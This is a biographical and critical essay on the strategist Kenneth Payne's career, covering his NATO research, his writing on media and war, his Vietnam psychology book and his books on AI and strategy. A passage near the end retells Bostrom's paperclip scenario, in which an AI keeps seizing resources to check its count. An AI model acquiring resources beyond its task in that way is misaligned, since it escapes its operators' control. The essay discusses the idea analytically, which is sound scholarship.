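# Kenneth Payne: from BBC journalism to Professor of Strategy at King's College London

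## Before King's: a doctorate, a defence think tank and the BBC

Kenneth Payne is Professor of Strategy at King's College London and has written four books on strategy. He studies how people, and more recently AI systems, make decisions about the use of force. His King's staff profile, *Professor Kenneth Payne*, lists his interests as strategic studies, political psychology and artificial intelligence. He began his university career after a doctorate in US foreign policy, a post at a defence think tank and several years at the BBC.

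### The field, the two departments and the ranks

Strategic studies is the academic field that examines strategy, meaning how states and groups use or threaten force for political ends. Strategy is hard because the opponent is also making choices. A general planning an attack has to guess what the defender will do, while the defender is guessing about the attack.

Political psychology is the study of how emotion, perception, personality and group life shape political decisions. Stanford University's *What is Political Psychology?* explains that some of its practitioners apply existing theories of thinking and social life to politics, while others build new theories for politics itself. Payne works where political psychology and strategy overlap. In a November 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, he called Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer whose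 writings on war are still read by strategists, "kind of a proto-psychologist". Clausewitz wanted to know how a gifted commander decides well in danger and on poor information, but he had no science of the mind to explain it.

Payne belongs to the Defence Studies Department, one of two departments at King's that study war and that outsiders easily confuse. It works from the Defence Academy at Shrivenham, between Swindon and Oxford. The historian Michael Howard founded the other, the Department of War Studies, which dates from 1962. It teaches civilian degrees, and King's College London's *War Studies at 60* reports more than 1,500 students across two undergraduate degrees, fourteen master's programmes and the doctorate. The two departments make up the School of Security Studies, according to King's College London's *Research*.

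The Defence Studies Department teaches people already in government service. It is the academic partner of the staff college, which, according to the Defence Academy's *Joint Services Command and Staff College*, trains British and allied officers and civil servants. On the college's Advanced Command and Staff Course, mid-ranking officers spend eleven months preparing for senior posts and can also take a master's degree. According to the department's research blog, Defence-in-Depth, its academics include political scientists, regional specialists and several kinds of historian. A strategist there spends much of the week with people who may later have to plan a military campaign.

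Biographies of Payne from different years give him different academic titles. The traditional British ranks, from junior to senior, are lecturer, senior lecturer, reader and professor. British universities have usually kept the title of professor for their most senior staff, so a reader is already an established scholar with a reputation for research. The Carnegie Council introduced Payne as a reader in 2021. UK Parliament's *Dr Kenneth Payne*, a record of his evidence to committees, lists him as the Defence Studies Department's deputy head and director of research in September 2022 and as Professor of Strategy in April 2023. He held the titles on those dates but may have been appointed earlier.

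### The order of the early career

Payne did his doctoral research before he worked as a BBC journalist. Some short biographies mention only one job before King's. *Kenneth Payne*, on the website of Hurst, one of his publishers, includes only "a former BBC journalist" about those years, so readers might assume that he was a reporter who later retrained as a scholar.

According to the author note in *The Media as an Instrument of War* (Payne, 2005), published in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, Payne had a PhD in US foreign policy and had completed a NATO Research Fellowship. Before joining the BBC, he ran the European Security programme at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank where he now holds a fellowship. At the BBC he was a news producer specialising in defence, security and intelligence.

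The note gives no date for the fellowship, but NATO (2001) announced that year's awards in June, under a programme that had supported research on the alliance since 1956. It listed Payne as one of two British fellows among 33 individual winners, with a project on what a European defence identity would mean for the alliance. The resulting paper, *The European Security and Defence Policy and the future of NATO*, dates the research to between August 2001 and late 2003. Payne ran the RUSI programme in 2002, and between July and December of that year he wrote for the institute's *Newsbrief* on NATO, the Irish referendum and German peacekeeping. By the time he finished the paper he was a defence analyst in the BBC's News Analysis and Research unit, so the fellowship overlapped with both jobs.

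Payne gave the Carnegie Council a shorter account, saying that he left academia "in the tail end of my Ph.D." to become a journalist and came back about ten years before the interview because the subject "kept gnawing away at me". This account leaves out RUSI and NATO, as a quick podcast answer might, and doesn't make clear whether he submitted his thesis before or after he left. The title page of the NATO paper gives his title as "Dr", so he had the degree by late 2003.

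Neither the *Parameters* note nor the King's and Hurst biographies give the thesis title, the university that awarded the degree or the year, and searches have not found the thesis.

### The NATO study

In his fellowship paper, Payne examined whether the European Union's new defence policy would weaken NATO, a question under debate at the time. The EU had set itself a "Headline Goal" of being able to send 60,000 troops abroad at fifty to sixty days' notice. In May 2003 its ministers announced that they had reached it. Payne commented that they had done so in quantity but not in quality.

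He thought two things limited the project. European forces lacked long-range transport aircraft, precision weapons and modern command networks, and European governments had to agree before they could act together. He therefore expected the EU to stick to small operations where Washington had little at stake, like the ones it had just run in Macedonia and the Congo. Where the United States was ready to intervene, he wrote, "US policy will prevail". He thought the greater danger to NATO was growing disagreement between America and Europe over which threats mattered and whether to meet them through alliances.

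This is fairly conventional alliance analysis, informed by conversations with officials and academics on the margins of conferences. Its explanations rest on budgets, equipment, voting rules and national interest. It also discusses perceptions of threat, but mostly as a fact about governments. A reader in 2003 would have had little reason to predict that Payne would make a career in the psychology of war.

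### The media as an instrument of war

Payne turned from alliances to reporters in the 2005 article, which he wrote while working as a news producer. He began by arguing that defeating the enemy's forces had seldom been enough to win the wars Western states had fought since the Cold War, from Somalia to Afghanistan. Success was political and depended on public opinion at home and abroad. Since reporters shape that opinion, a commander gains by controlling what they report, however hard they try to be fair. Payne's title is therefore a claim about the effects of journalism, and it can be true even if every journalist is honest.

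The law, by contrast, protects journalists. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 dealt mainly with captured correspondents, whom armies had to treat humanely. The 1977 Protocol to the Conventions went further. Under it, journalists on dangerous missions in areas of armed conflict count as civilians, and armies may not attack them provided they "take no action adversely affecting their status as civilians". They also have to look different from soldiers, for instance by not wearing uniform. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, though its forces have long treated reporters as noncombatants. Payne argues that this neutral status in law is different from being neutral in fact.

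Armies, meanwhile, try to influence reporters. US Army manuals of the period classed public affairs as a "related activity" of information operations, and required staff to record each outlet's political slant and whether it supported or opposed the coalition. The manuals also covered outright deception. One cited Egypt, where the press reported before the 1973 crossing of the Suez Canal that officers could take leave for the pilgrimage to Mecca.

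During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the main tool was embedding, or attaching a reporter to a military unit. Reporters had accompanied American troops in Normandy and Vietnam, but in Iraq each had to stay with one unit. Payne finds that embedding had two advantages for the military.

- The reporter sees only what the unit sees. A study by the Project for Excellence in Journalism found embedded reports rich in detail and short of context. The army also picks the units, and so decides which parts of the war get coverage. No embedded reporter watched the air attacks on the Republican Guard's Medina division, or the Special Forces in the western desert.
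- The reporter comes to like the soldiers. Payne writes of a "Stockholm syndrome", the popular name for a hostage's attachment to the captor, which shows when a correspondent starts saying "we". George Wilson of the *National Journal* said afterwards that he had in effect put himself "in a position to be a propagandist".

In the article, Payne draws on psychology only for the second of these, and only lightly. He calls the link between shared hardship and bias "plausible" and offers testimony for it, not experiments.

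Embedding also distracted from how little the military was releasing about the wider campaign. At the coalition's press centre in Qatar, other journalists applauded when Michael Wolff of *New York Magazine* asked why they should stay. The shortage of strategic detail suited a small invasion force that relied on surprise. But the military never fully controlled what was reported. *The Washington Post* quoted a senior American general, William Wallace, as saying that the enemy was not the one his side had war-gamed against.

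Payne's example of failed control is Fallujah in April 2004. US Marines moved against insurgents in the town. Reports of hardship and wrecked streets led to political pressure to limit the assault, and the Marines withdrew in favour of a nominal Iraqi authority. The insurgents kept their stronghold. Payne quotes the commentator Ralph Peters, who wrote that the Marines "were beaten by al-Jazeera" and that the answer was to fight faster, before media coverage could affect the outcome. Payne doubts that speed would be enough, since some freelancer or local with a satellite phone will usually get the story out. But he accepts most of Peters's diagnosis, on thin evidence. His cited source for the Fallujah story is Peters's newspaper column, and he cites no official who took part in the decision to stop. The sequence of events fits his account, but it would also fit one in which the reporting was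 only part of the reason for the withdrawal.

The article's firmest objection to attacking reporters who can cause an army to lose a battle comes from the lawyer Alexandre Balguy-Gallois, who held that the media are not a legitimate target even when one side is using them for propaganda. Payne's own evidence makes this objection stronger than he acknowledges, because he has just shown that embedding can turn a scrupulous reporter into an asset for one side. If being useful to a belligerent cancelled a reporter's protection, every embedded correspondent in Iraq would have been a legitimate target, and civilian status under the Protocol would protect almost nobody near the fighting.

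Payne contrasts Balguy-Gallois's view with a 1999 opinion from the Pentagon's general counsel. The counsel wrote that civilian media are not normally lawful targets, but that an army may use the minimum necessary force to shut down broadcasts that directly interfere with its mission. The examples were radio stations in Rwanda and Somalia that had urged listeners to violence. Payne takes this to mean that media may lose their protection if they are not impartial. His reading is looser than the opinion, which depends on how a broadcast affects the mission. A biased newspaper that had no such effect would keep its protection under the counsel's test. The Protocol's condition also concerns a journalist's actions, not opinions.

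Payne goes on mostly to list difficulties rather than to argue for attacking reporters. NATO bombed the Belgrade headquarters of the Serbian state broadcaster in April 1999, killing about ten staff. That broadcaster was at least an arm of its government, and even then some allied ambassadors doubted that it was a military target. An independent channel showing civilian casualties is much harder to judge, and an army has to decide whether to jam it, discredit it, answer it or just keep its crews away. Payne also looks at three occasions in 2003 when coalition forces hit or may have hit journalists in Iraq, one of them involving a BBC team under John Simpson, and finds no evidence of intent. He reasons as a strategist about the strike on Al-Jazeera's Baghdad office, arguing that the lasting outrage would have far outweighed the value of a short break in broadcasting.

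The International News Safety Institute counted 51 media workers killed in the war by late August 2004. Payne ends the article by discussing their growing vulnerability and suggesting that "perhaps it is time to consider a new humanitarian law" for the reporting of war. Balguy-Gallois had also wanted a new legal instrument, to reaffirm the protection journalists already had. Payne does not say whether his would do the same, or how it would distinguish a reporter whom one side finds useful from one who has taken part in the conflict.

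## Return to academic life and the two 2015 books on the psychology of war

Payne returned to university life in stages between about 2008 and early 2011. He was a visiting fellow at Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism when *Studies in Conflict & Terrorism* published *Winning the Battle of Ideas* (Payne, 2009), which the journal had received in February 2008. In January 2011 the same journal published *Building the Base* (Payne, 2011), which lists his address at the Defence Studies Department in Shrivenham. This is the earliest trace of him at King's, though he may already have been there when he submitted the article in February 2010. Either date fits his recollection in November 2021 that he had come back about ten years earlier.

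He kept ties with Oxford. In June 2015 the publisher of *The Psychology of Modern Conflict* (Payne, 2015) described him as a lecturer at King's and a research associate at Oxford's Centre for International Studies. An undated author note on a bookseller's page, Wob's *Books by Kenneth Payne*, describes him as a senior lecturer at King's, a senior member of St Antony's College, Oxford, and a former visiting fellow in International Relations at the university. The note lists only the two 2015 books as previous work, so it probably accompanied his third, published in 2018. King's also mentions a visiting fellowship at Oxford but gives no date or department.

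The abstract of a French *Book review* in the archive of Sciences Po, a Paris university, describes Payne as a former student of two political psychologists, Yuen Foong Khong and David Houghton. If so, his interest in the field may be older than his publications suggest.

### From audiences to strategists

At first Payne continued to write about the subject of his 2005 article, how armies and governments influence opinion. His "Waging Communication War" appeared in Parameters' *Volume 38, Number 2* (2008). A critical blog post, *More on information warfare directed at the American public* (Old Hickory's Weblog, 2008), quotes a passage in which he called communication a "force multiplier" and judged General David Petraeus's appearances before Congress useful for building support at home. The blogger took this as an argument for aiming propaganda at Americans, although the passage describes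 a benefit and doesn't recommend a policy.

In *Winning the Battle of Ideas* he compared al-Qaeda's propaganda with the British and American response. Payne defines propaganda as a deliberate attempt to use a story to persuade the public that a particular idea is right. It can be true, and usually works better if it is, because a propagandist caught lying loses credibility. In al-Qaeda's story, Western aggressors and corrupt local rulers keep Muslims from a pure Islamic community, so violence is self-defence, killing civilians is fair retaliation and martyrdom is glorious. Mohammad Sidique Khan, one of the London bombers of July 2005, covered all the main points of this story in a few sentences of his video testament.

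Payne thought the story had produced a steady supply of recruits but had failed to move the masses. In a 2005 Pew poll, 57 per cent of Jordanian Muslims thought violence against civilians was often or sometimes justified, yet very few people joined al-Qaeda, and researchers had found no psychological profile that distinguished those who did. He also expected people with entrenched views to find plenty of information that confirmed them. He therefore set modest aims for Western propagandists, who should support those who already agreed and keep the mistrustful from becoming hostile.

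In *Building the Base* Payne turned from audiences to the people planning the violence. He compared the ideas of three jihadi strategists, Abu Ubeid al-Qurashi, Abu Musab al-Suri and Abu Bakr Naji, with Che Guevara's "focoism". Mao had taught that guerrillas must first organise the population politically. Guevara came to believe that a small armed band, the *foco*, could create the conditions for revolution by fighting. He tried this in the Congo and then in Bolivia, where he had recruited no local peasants after six months and died after eleven. Payne finds that the jihadis share Guevara's faith in violence and his use of foreign fighters and bases in marginal territory. He suggests that Western governments should treat urban terrorism as a diversion and concentrate on the contest for land. Al-Qurashi cited articles from *Parameters*, the journal Payne had been writing for.

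The three men's writings are good evidence of how they reasoned but weaker evidence of why anyone planted a bomb, since Payne describes the movement as fragmented and often local in outlook. He insists in the article that al-Qaeda's violence was "instrumental", a means to political ends, and not just revenge or despair. Four years later, having moved on from what strategists write to how they think, he argued that hurt pride and wishful thinking had shaped the strategy of the United States. Both positions can be true, because people with a clear purpose may still reason badly about how to achieve it, and he had already noted focoism's poor results.

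### The Psychology of Strategy

In *The Psychology of Strategy: Exploring Rationality in the Vietnam War* (Payne, 2015), Payne asks how strategists decide what they want from a war and how to get it, and why they so often misunderstand what violence can do. He draws his evidence from the administrations of Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon.

Payne argues against the rational-actor model, in which a leader ranks the possible outcomes, estimates how likely each is under each policy, picks the policy with the best expected result and revises the estimates as news comes in. He accepts that wars have purposes but doubts that leaders choose or pursue them this way. His blog post *Behavioural Strategy* (Payne, 2015), published shortly before the book, drew on economics, where the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had shown how far real choices depart from the rational ideal.

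T. Greer reviewed the book and its 2018 successor in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Psychology of Strategy & Strategy, Evolution, and War*. The review groups Payne's psychological ideas under three headings.

- **Unconscious bias.** People overestimate their chances in risky ventures and their control over events. They also put other people's behaviour down to character when circumstances explain it better.
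- **Emotion.** Anger makes people more certain of their beliefs, so an angry president weighs a strategy differently from a sad one. After one leak to *The New York Times*, Nixon rang Henry Kissinger at least ten times.
- **Esteem.** People want the good opinion of others, and they feel an insult to their group as an insult to themselves.

Greer also describes Payne's use of loss aversion, an idea from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory. Suppose people can have £500 for certain or toss a coin for £1,000 or nothing. Both options are worth £500 on average, and most people take the certain money. If they must instead either pay £500 or toss a coin to pay £1,000 or nothing, most gamble, although the averages are again equal. Losses also weigh more heavily than gains of the same size, which is why many people refuse an even bet to win or lose £100.

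Payne uses loss aversion to explain Clausewitz's claim that defence is stronger than attack, which he admitted in *On the psychology of defence* (Payne, 2016) had long puzzled him. Troops will suffer more to keep a valley they think of as theirs than to take someone else's. A commander trying to win back lost ground should be bold for the same reason, even though he is attacking. The effect depends on who feels they are losing something, and in Vietnam both sides could feel that. Washington was defending an ally, and Hanoi regarded the South as part of its own country. Loss aversion helps to explain why neither gave up easily, but not which would outlast the other.

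### Escalation in Vietnam, step by step

In 1965 Johnson could either let the South Vietnamese government fall or commit American bombers and troops in large numbers, and he chose to escalate. The psychology Payne describes applies to each stage of that decision.

The first stage was settling on an aim. In a March 1965 memo, John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence, put percentages on American objectives. He gave 70 per cent to avoiding a humiliating defeat and divided the rest between keeping South Vietnam out of Chinese hands and giving its people a freer life. Greer reports that Payne found scores of decisions in which officials were trying more to protect their standing than to beat the enemy.

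For anyone with that aim, withdrawal meant a certain loss, and escalation was a gamble that might avoid it. Prospect theory predicts that people facing such a choice will gamble. George Ball, a senior official, argued against escalation, and Payne calls him "the administration's in-house Cassandra", after the prophetess whom nobody believed. Michael Warren (2015), in a *Book review* for the London School of Economics, would have liked more on how the group around Johnson pushed its doubters aside.

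American planners stepped up the bombing of North Vietnam gradually, expecting Hanoi to give in as the damage mounted. Payne uses research on fear to explain why it did not. In 1958 the neuroscientist Joseph Brady gave repeated electric shocks to two sets of monkeys, one of which could pull a lever to delay them. The monkeys with the lever died of stomach ulcers and the others survived, which suggested that having control is itself a strain. Payne also cites studies that contradict Brady's result. Warren concludes from the discussion that a bomber should strike hard before the population gets used to the attacks. Brady's experiment gives that conclusion little support, since he varied control over the shocks and not how fast they built up.

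On the ground, General William Westmoreland reasoned that he would win once his forces killed enemy soldiers faster than Hanoi could replace them. He had enormous amounts of data on casualties but left out the enemy's willingness to keep absorbing them, which body counts could not measure. Payne writes that for Westmoreland "what he saw was all there was", borrowing Kahneman's explanation that people build a confident story from the evidence they have and give too little weight to what is missing.

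When force failed to produce the expected result, the administration added more. Payne blames this on concern for reputation and a mistaken idea of what escalation could achieve. Each reinforcement would also have made leaving more humiliating, so the concern for reputation grew stronger as the policy failed.

### Separating psychology from politics

McNaughton's memo, Payne's most striking piece of evidence, can be read another way. Beside the 70 per cent, McNaughton noted that a humiliating defeat would damage America's "reputation as a guarantor". Even calm officials have good reason to guard that reputation when their government has promised to defend dozens of allies, because deterrence depends on those promises being believed. Johnson also had to think about voters and Congress. Pride, alliance policy and domestic politics all pushed him in the same direction, and a single decision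 can't show how much each contributed.

Warren comes close to this objection when he asks why Nixon felt so invested in the war if it had been so personal for Johnson. Two presidents of different parties and temperaments kept fighting, which suggests that their situation mattered more than their personalities. Payne's account of group esteem partly answers this, since any president is likely to feel the nation's honour as his own. But if every president feels that way, the feeling can't explain why some leaders accept a defeat and others don't. George Ball's example supports Payne's case better. Ball served in Johnson's administration and had the same allies to consider, but he reached the opposite conclusion, so the situation alone did not determine the choice.

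Payne's choice of Vietnam raises a further problem. In *Strategy is psychology*, an article for *The Irish Times*, he explains that he picked the war partly because the strategists' simplifications "turned out to be so wide of the mark". Vietnam therefore provides vivid examples, but it can't show how often such biases lead to disaster, because leaders who won their wars may have been just as overconfident. Payne replies in the article that his point is larger than Vietnam, and that scholars and strategists can now take Clausewitz's interest in the mind further. That is a fair defence of the subject, but it doesn't solve the problem of measurement.

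Reviewers mostly liked the book. *Survival*'s reviewer thought its inventory of biases would be valuable to people who advise on national security. Greer's review in The Strategy Bridge was the toughest. Greer complains that Payne calls rationalist models deeply flawed without proposing a replacement, and that he offers neither testable hypotheses nor a framework that a working strategist could use. Greer also cites research in which optimism bias differed between East Asian and Western populations, and asks whether Payne has written a psychology only of Western strategy. This objection does little harm to Payne's account of Johnson and Nixon, but it limits what he can claim about strategists in general.

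Payne concedes much of this. Greer notes that in both books Payne laments how hard it is to establish firmly how psychology shapes strategy. The Vietnam book makes a strong case that American leaders did not reason as the rational-actor model assumes, but it is still unclear how much of the escalation their psychology caused.

### The Psychology of Modern Conflict

Payne's other book of June 2015, *The Psychology of Modern Conflict*, is about whole societies. He starts from the puzzle that human nature changes very slowly, yet warfare has changed enormously since the Second World War. He asks whether the way Western democracies fight still has anything in common with the way hunter-gatherers fought, and answers that both act for the sake of honour.

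In Payne's account, evolution left people with a range of possible behaviours, and circumstances help to decide which appear. One is violence against outsiders who compete for scarce resources. Another is cooperation, which he explains using the biologist Robert Trivers's idea of reciprocal altruism, an account of why an animal might help another that is not its relative. If a hunter with spare meat gives some to a hungry neighbour, the hunter might lose 1 unit of benefit while the neighbour gains 3. If the neighbour returns the favour when their luck reverses, each ends up 2 units better off. This works as long as people meet again and remember who cheated.

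A soldier who dies for a nation of strangers cannot have the favour returned. Payne explains this sacrifice through shared stories about identity, which let people feel attached to a group far larger than their kin, and through honour. He describes honour as public self-sacrifice that follows a society's code and earns the esteem of others.

He also thinks humans have been domesticating themselves for 10,000 to 20,000 years. The Soviet biologists Dmitri Belyaev and Lyudmila Trut turned wild foxes into something like dogs in a few generations by breeding from those with the shortest startle responses. Payne suggests life in larger, more cultured groups did something similar to people, and that violence declined as a result. Following Azar Gat and Steven Pinker, he adds that modern liberal societies have made violence a poor way to get ahead.

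From this he builds his account of liberal war. He defines a liberal society as one that broadly lets people do as they wish provided they hurt nobody else. That rule requires people to consider the interests of others, so he concludes that liberalism depends on altruism and empathy. Taken to its logical end, liberalism expands the group that deserves fair treatment to all of humanity, which might explain why liberal states sometimes intervene abroad to protect other people's rights. Payne knows that most people's sympathies are much narrower, and that many soldiers say they fight for the comrades beside them.

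Payne's most surprising conclusion is that liberal civilians are closer to the honour of hunter-gatherers than their own soldiers are. Modern armies rely on discipline, hierarchy and tradition, which often win battles but were not necessarily part of early human warfare. Army and society still both value sacrificing oneself for the group. But Payne describes honour so broadly that it would cover the warriors of almost any society, including very illiberal ones. By his own account, liberal war is distinctive in how many people count as members of the group.

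The book appears to have received no journal reviews, only endorsements on the publisher's page. Richard Ned Lebow of King's praised it there as nuanced and non-deterministic, though he was not a detached judge, since Payne draws on Lebow's own argument that states often fight for esteem.

### Checking an evolutionary explanation

Psychologists can usually imagine more than one ancestral problem that a trait would have solved, and nobody can rerun the Stone Age to find out which explanation is right. Payne's idea of an evolved repertoire of violent and cooperative behaviour is especially hard to refute, because war counts as evidence for one half and peace for the other. To test it, he would have to specify in advance which conditions bring out which behaviour. His argument about payoffs is a start, since it implies that violence should return wherever it becomes profitable again, but an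 economist with no interest in evolution would predict the same.

The evidence about early humans is also mixed. Greer, writing about war-driven accounts of human evolution, points out that archaeologists find plenty of signs of war in the Mesolithic, the period after the last ice age, but far fewer in the much longer Pleistocene, when humans evolved. Between 10 and 15 per cent of foraging societies had no experience of war when anthropologists first met them. These peaceful foragers are only a small problem for Payne, because the human repertoire he describes allows for peace. The thin Pleistocene record is a bigger problem, because his argument depends on fighting having been common for long enough to shape human nature.

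Payne addresses two of the objections in his introduction. He answers the charge of determinism by saying that most traits depend on many genes and that upbringing and surroundings alter how those genes are expressed. He also admits that there is little direct evidence on whether skill in combat is inherited. The closest evidence he offers comes from Thomas Frisell and colleagues, who examined every conviction for violent crime in Sweden from 1973 to 2004 and found that such crime runs in families. Payne notes that families share homes as well as genes, and that crime differs from war because the community doesn't approve of it. Frisell's group later studied twins and siblings to try to separate genes from upbringing, but that study was also about crime.

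Payne rightly calls his answer on whether modern life has had time to breed less violent men "tentative". Belyaev and Trut chose which foxes would breed, but nobody has run such an experiment on humans. Over the same 10,000 years people also acquired farms, cities, courts and police, any of which could have reduced violence without genetic change. Much of what Payne writes about liberal war would stand even if such social changes alone explained any decline in violence, because a society can teach its members to honour sacrifice and to sympathise with strangers.

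## From human evolution to artificial intelligence: the books of 2018 and 2021

Payne came to artificial intelligence through his work on the human mind. He told the Carnegie Council that the AI part of his career was "a sort of serendipitous accident" that happened while he was thinking about how conflict had shaped human intelligence and how intelligence had shaped warfare. If strategy depends on the kind of mind that makes it, artificial intelligence ought to make strategy differently from humans.

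In November 2015, in *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command* (Payne, 2015), Payne introduced a paper on AI and strategy that he had written with Kareem Ayoub, an AI researcher at Oxford. Mission command is the British military's practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them work out how. Payne expected autonomous weapons to strain it, because they act too fast for a senior officer to supervise and nobody can brief them for every contingency. People often discover what they want from a war, and how hard they will fight for it, only once it is under way. He was still raising that problem in 2021.

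By May 2016 he was writing a book on evolution and strategy that ended by asking whether machines would make good strategists. His answer, in *Strategy, creativity and artificial intelligence* (Payne, 2016), was "yes, but not yet, or any time soon". He presented the whole argument at Oxford on 1 November 2016, in a talk listed on OxTalks, the university's events site, as "Strategy Evolves from Apes to Artificial Intelligence". The book appeared two years later as *Strategy, Evolution, and War* (Payne, 2018), in three parts, on evolution, culture and machines.

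### Chimpanzees, numbers and theory of mind

Payne counts only two revolutions in the history of strategy. The first, about 100,000 years ago, gave humans language, self-reflection and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. The second, AI, has only just begun.

He started the project after reading *Chimpanzee Politics*, the primatologist Frans de Waal's account of the struggle for dominance in a colony at Arnhem. De Waal thought chimpanzees strategised by instinct. Payne told his Oxford audience that this exaggerated the difference between chimpanzees and humans, since chimpanzees can think a little about what others intend and humans do much of their strategic thinking unconsciously.

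He illustrated the difference with an experiment from 2014. Two chimpanzees sat back to back and each chose a shape. One won if the shapes matched and the other won if they differed, so both had to avoid being predictable. They came very close to the mathematically best pattern of play and adjusted quickly when the experimenters changed the rewards. Humans did worse. Payne argues that the chimpanzees just followed the rewards, while the humans overcomplicated the game by trying to read each other's minds. That is plausible, but the scores alone can't establish it, because people who were just slower to spot patterns would also have played badly.

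Chimpanzees also fight something like wars. At Gombe in Tanzania, one group spent years destroying its neighbours, leaving perhaps a couple of females alive. Chimpanzee patrols typically attack when they outnumber their victims by about ten to one, and otherwise retreat silently.

Payne explains the value of such odds with a law that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. Suppose 10 fighters meet 5 equally good ones in a melee where anyone can attack anyone. Each of the 5 faces two attackers on average, while each of the 10 faces half an attacker. Lanchester therefore measured fighting strength by the square of the numbers, here 100 against 25, so a side twice as large is four times as strong. The difference between the two squares stays constant during the fight, so when all 5 are dead, the larger side has the square root of 75 fighters left, or between 8 and 9. In a series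 of duels, each side would have lost 5.

The law also explains the appeal of an ambush. Ten fighters who catch an equal force in two separate groups of five would kill all ten and still have about seven left. Payne stresses that this is an abstraction and won't match real battles precisely. He argues that people who lived with frequent violence had a strong reason to form bigger groups, which meant cooperating with people who weren't relatives. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar estimated from the brains of other primates that a natural human group has about 150 members. Keeping track of that many allies and rivals takes theory of mind, and so does deceiving an enemy, which a weaker side can do to make up for its smaller numbers.

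Lanchester's arithmetic shows why a group gains from an extra fighter, but not why anyone would volunteer to be that fighter, since a person who hangs back shares in the victory at less risk. Greer makes this objection in The Strategy Bridge. In the Oxford talk, Payne had borrowed an answer from the scholars Samuel Bowles and Peter Turchin, who argue that frequent war eliminates groups that tolerate shirkers. He added that in experiments people often cooperate with a stranger they will never meet again, even when they would gain more by cheating.

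The answer works only if early war was common enough. Payne cited a hunter-gatherer community in 1840s California with 1,450 violent deaths a year per 100,000 people, compared with 0.33 battle deaths per 100,000 for the world in 2007. But a nineteenth-century community is weak evidence about the Pleistocene, for which the record is thin. People may well have evolved the ability to infer what others are thinking for other reasons, such as finding mates, raising children or sharing food, and Payne's argument about machines would be almost as strong if they had.

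### Why the bomb was not a revolution

In the part on culture, Payne asks whether technology changed this inherited psychology by examining the ancient Greeks, Clausewitz and the Napoleonic Wars, and nuclear weapons. Greek infantry fought in formations that pitted one man against another, so having more men mattered less than in a melee. The Greeks also used writing to reflect on war. Payne calls writing an early form of artificial intelligence, because it let people do some of their thinking outside their heads.

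Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for him, because one bomb can do as much damage as a thousand-bomber raid, which breaks any link between numbers and strength. The political scientist Robert Jervis called them revolutionary. He argued that no state could defend itself against them, so they worked only by threatening punishment, and both sides in a war could be annihilated. Payne replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Payne, 2018), an article for the journal *Survival*, that armies had used both defence and punishment long before 1945. More importantly, the people deciding whether to use the bomb had the same fears and made the same misjudgements as earlier strategists. Kennedy and Khrushchev, for example, still had to guess what the other was thinking.

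Jervis and Payne disagree partly about what "revolution" means. Jervis judged the bomb by its consequences, while Payne reserves the word for a change in what makes the decisions. No weapon could ever meet Payne's definition, but AI does so almost automatically.

Aaron Cross, a US Army major who reviewed *Strategy, Evolution, and War* for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, thought this was the weakest part of the book, and noted that Payne acknowledges the weakness. Three Western cases can't show that human strategy has stayed the same across all cultures.

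### A strategist without a body

The last part of the book distinguishes tactical AI, which does one military job, from artificial general intelligence, which could handle many kinds of problem. Tactical AI already existed. In Oxford, Payne described a program that had learned to fly a model helicopter upside down and another that had repeatedly beaten a retired US Air Force colonel in simulated dogfights.

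He expected such systems to push people out of quick decisions, whatever governments promised about keeping a "man in the loop". British forces fighting the Taliban in Helmand had time to consult lawyers in London, but he said they would not have that time against an autonomous system run by a technologically advanced opponent.

General AI raises the question of what a machine would be trying to do. In Defence in Depth's *Part 2 consciousness and strategy what will AI want* (2016), Payne traces human motives to the body. People die, so evolution gave them a drive to survive and have children. Their conscious attention is narrow, so emotions mark what is urgent. They depend on a group, so they guard their standing in it and favour their relatives. A machine that runs many processes at once, has no natural lifespan and inherits no genes would have no obvious need for any of this. It might protect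 itself to finish a task, but it wouldn't feel obliged to defend its prestige.

The Vietnam book suggests what difference that could make. A machine in the place of Johnson's officials would have felt no humiliation and might have seen little reason to send more troops. But it might also have served Johnson badly, because he cared about avoiding humiliation. Payne makes the general point in the *Survival* article that a machine's lack of human quirks is an advantage when those quirks lead to bad decisions, but a danger when they are part of what people want.

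Payne also returns to loss aversion, his explanation for the strength of defence. A machine feels no attachment to what it holds, so he expects AI to help the attacker, who also benefits from speed and surprise. The argument is sound for a machine that decides for itself when to give up, but weaker when a government sends robots to defend its own territory, because the people in charge would be as reluctant as ever to lose it.

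People also settle for results that are good enough, and a machine may not. In the talk, Payne illustrated this with a version of a scenario by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone asks a very capable AI to check that there are 100 paperclips. It counts 100, but it could have made a mistake, so it counts again. It can never be completely certain, so it keeps counting and seizes more and more resources to do so. The AI has no malice, but the person who gave the order forgot to say when to stop.

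Orders also change during a war. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers were afraid and confused, and worked out what to do as they went. Payne thinks their emotions were not necessarily a weakness. A machine with fixed instructions to escalate whenever its side's credibility was at stake might act before anyone could reconsider.

Ryan Shaffer (2019), in a review also titled *Strategy, Evolution, and War*, called the book "highly speculative" and warned that readers who wanted empirical research would be disappointed. Payne had acknowledged how speculative it was. He gives good reasons to think that a machine without a body would lack human motives, but he doesn't establish how it would behave instead, which he calls "a matter of considerable debate" in the *Survival* article. He was also thinking of systems like AlphaGo, the Go program built by Google's DeepMind, which learned to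 maximise its chances of winning. The language models he later tested learn from human writing, and could pick up human habits of reasoning from it without having a body.

### I, Warbot

Payne was a reader in International Relations when Hurst published *I, Warbot* (Payne, 2021) in June 2021. The title adapts *I, Robot*, the book in which Isaac Asimov set out three laws for fictional robots. A robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm. It must obey people unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. Andy Hedgecock, reviewing the book for the *Morning Star* in *Killing machines have no moral compass*, reports Payne's objections that laws against harming people are useless for machines designed for violence, and that Asimov's laws don't allow for learning systems that behave in ways nobody anticipated.

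Payne therefore wrote three rules of his own, which War on the Rocks' *Warbots* reproduces. A warbot should kill only the people its user wants it to kill, and do so as humanely as possible. It should understand its user's intentions and "work creatively to achieve them". It should protect the humans on its own side and sacrifice itself to do so, though not unconditionally.

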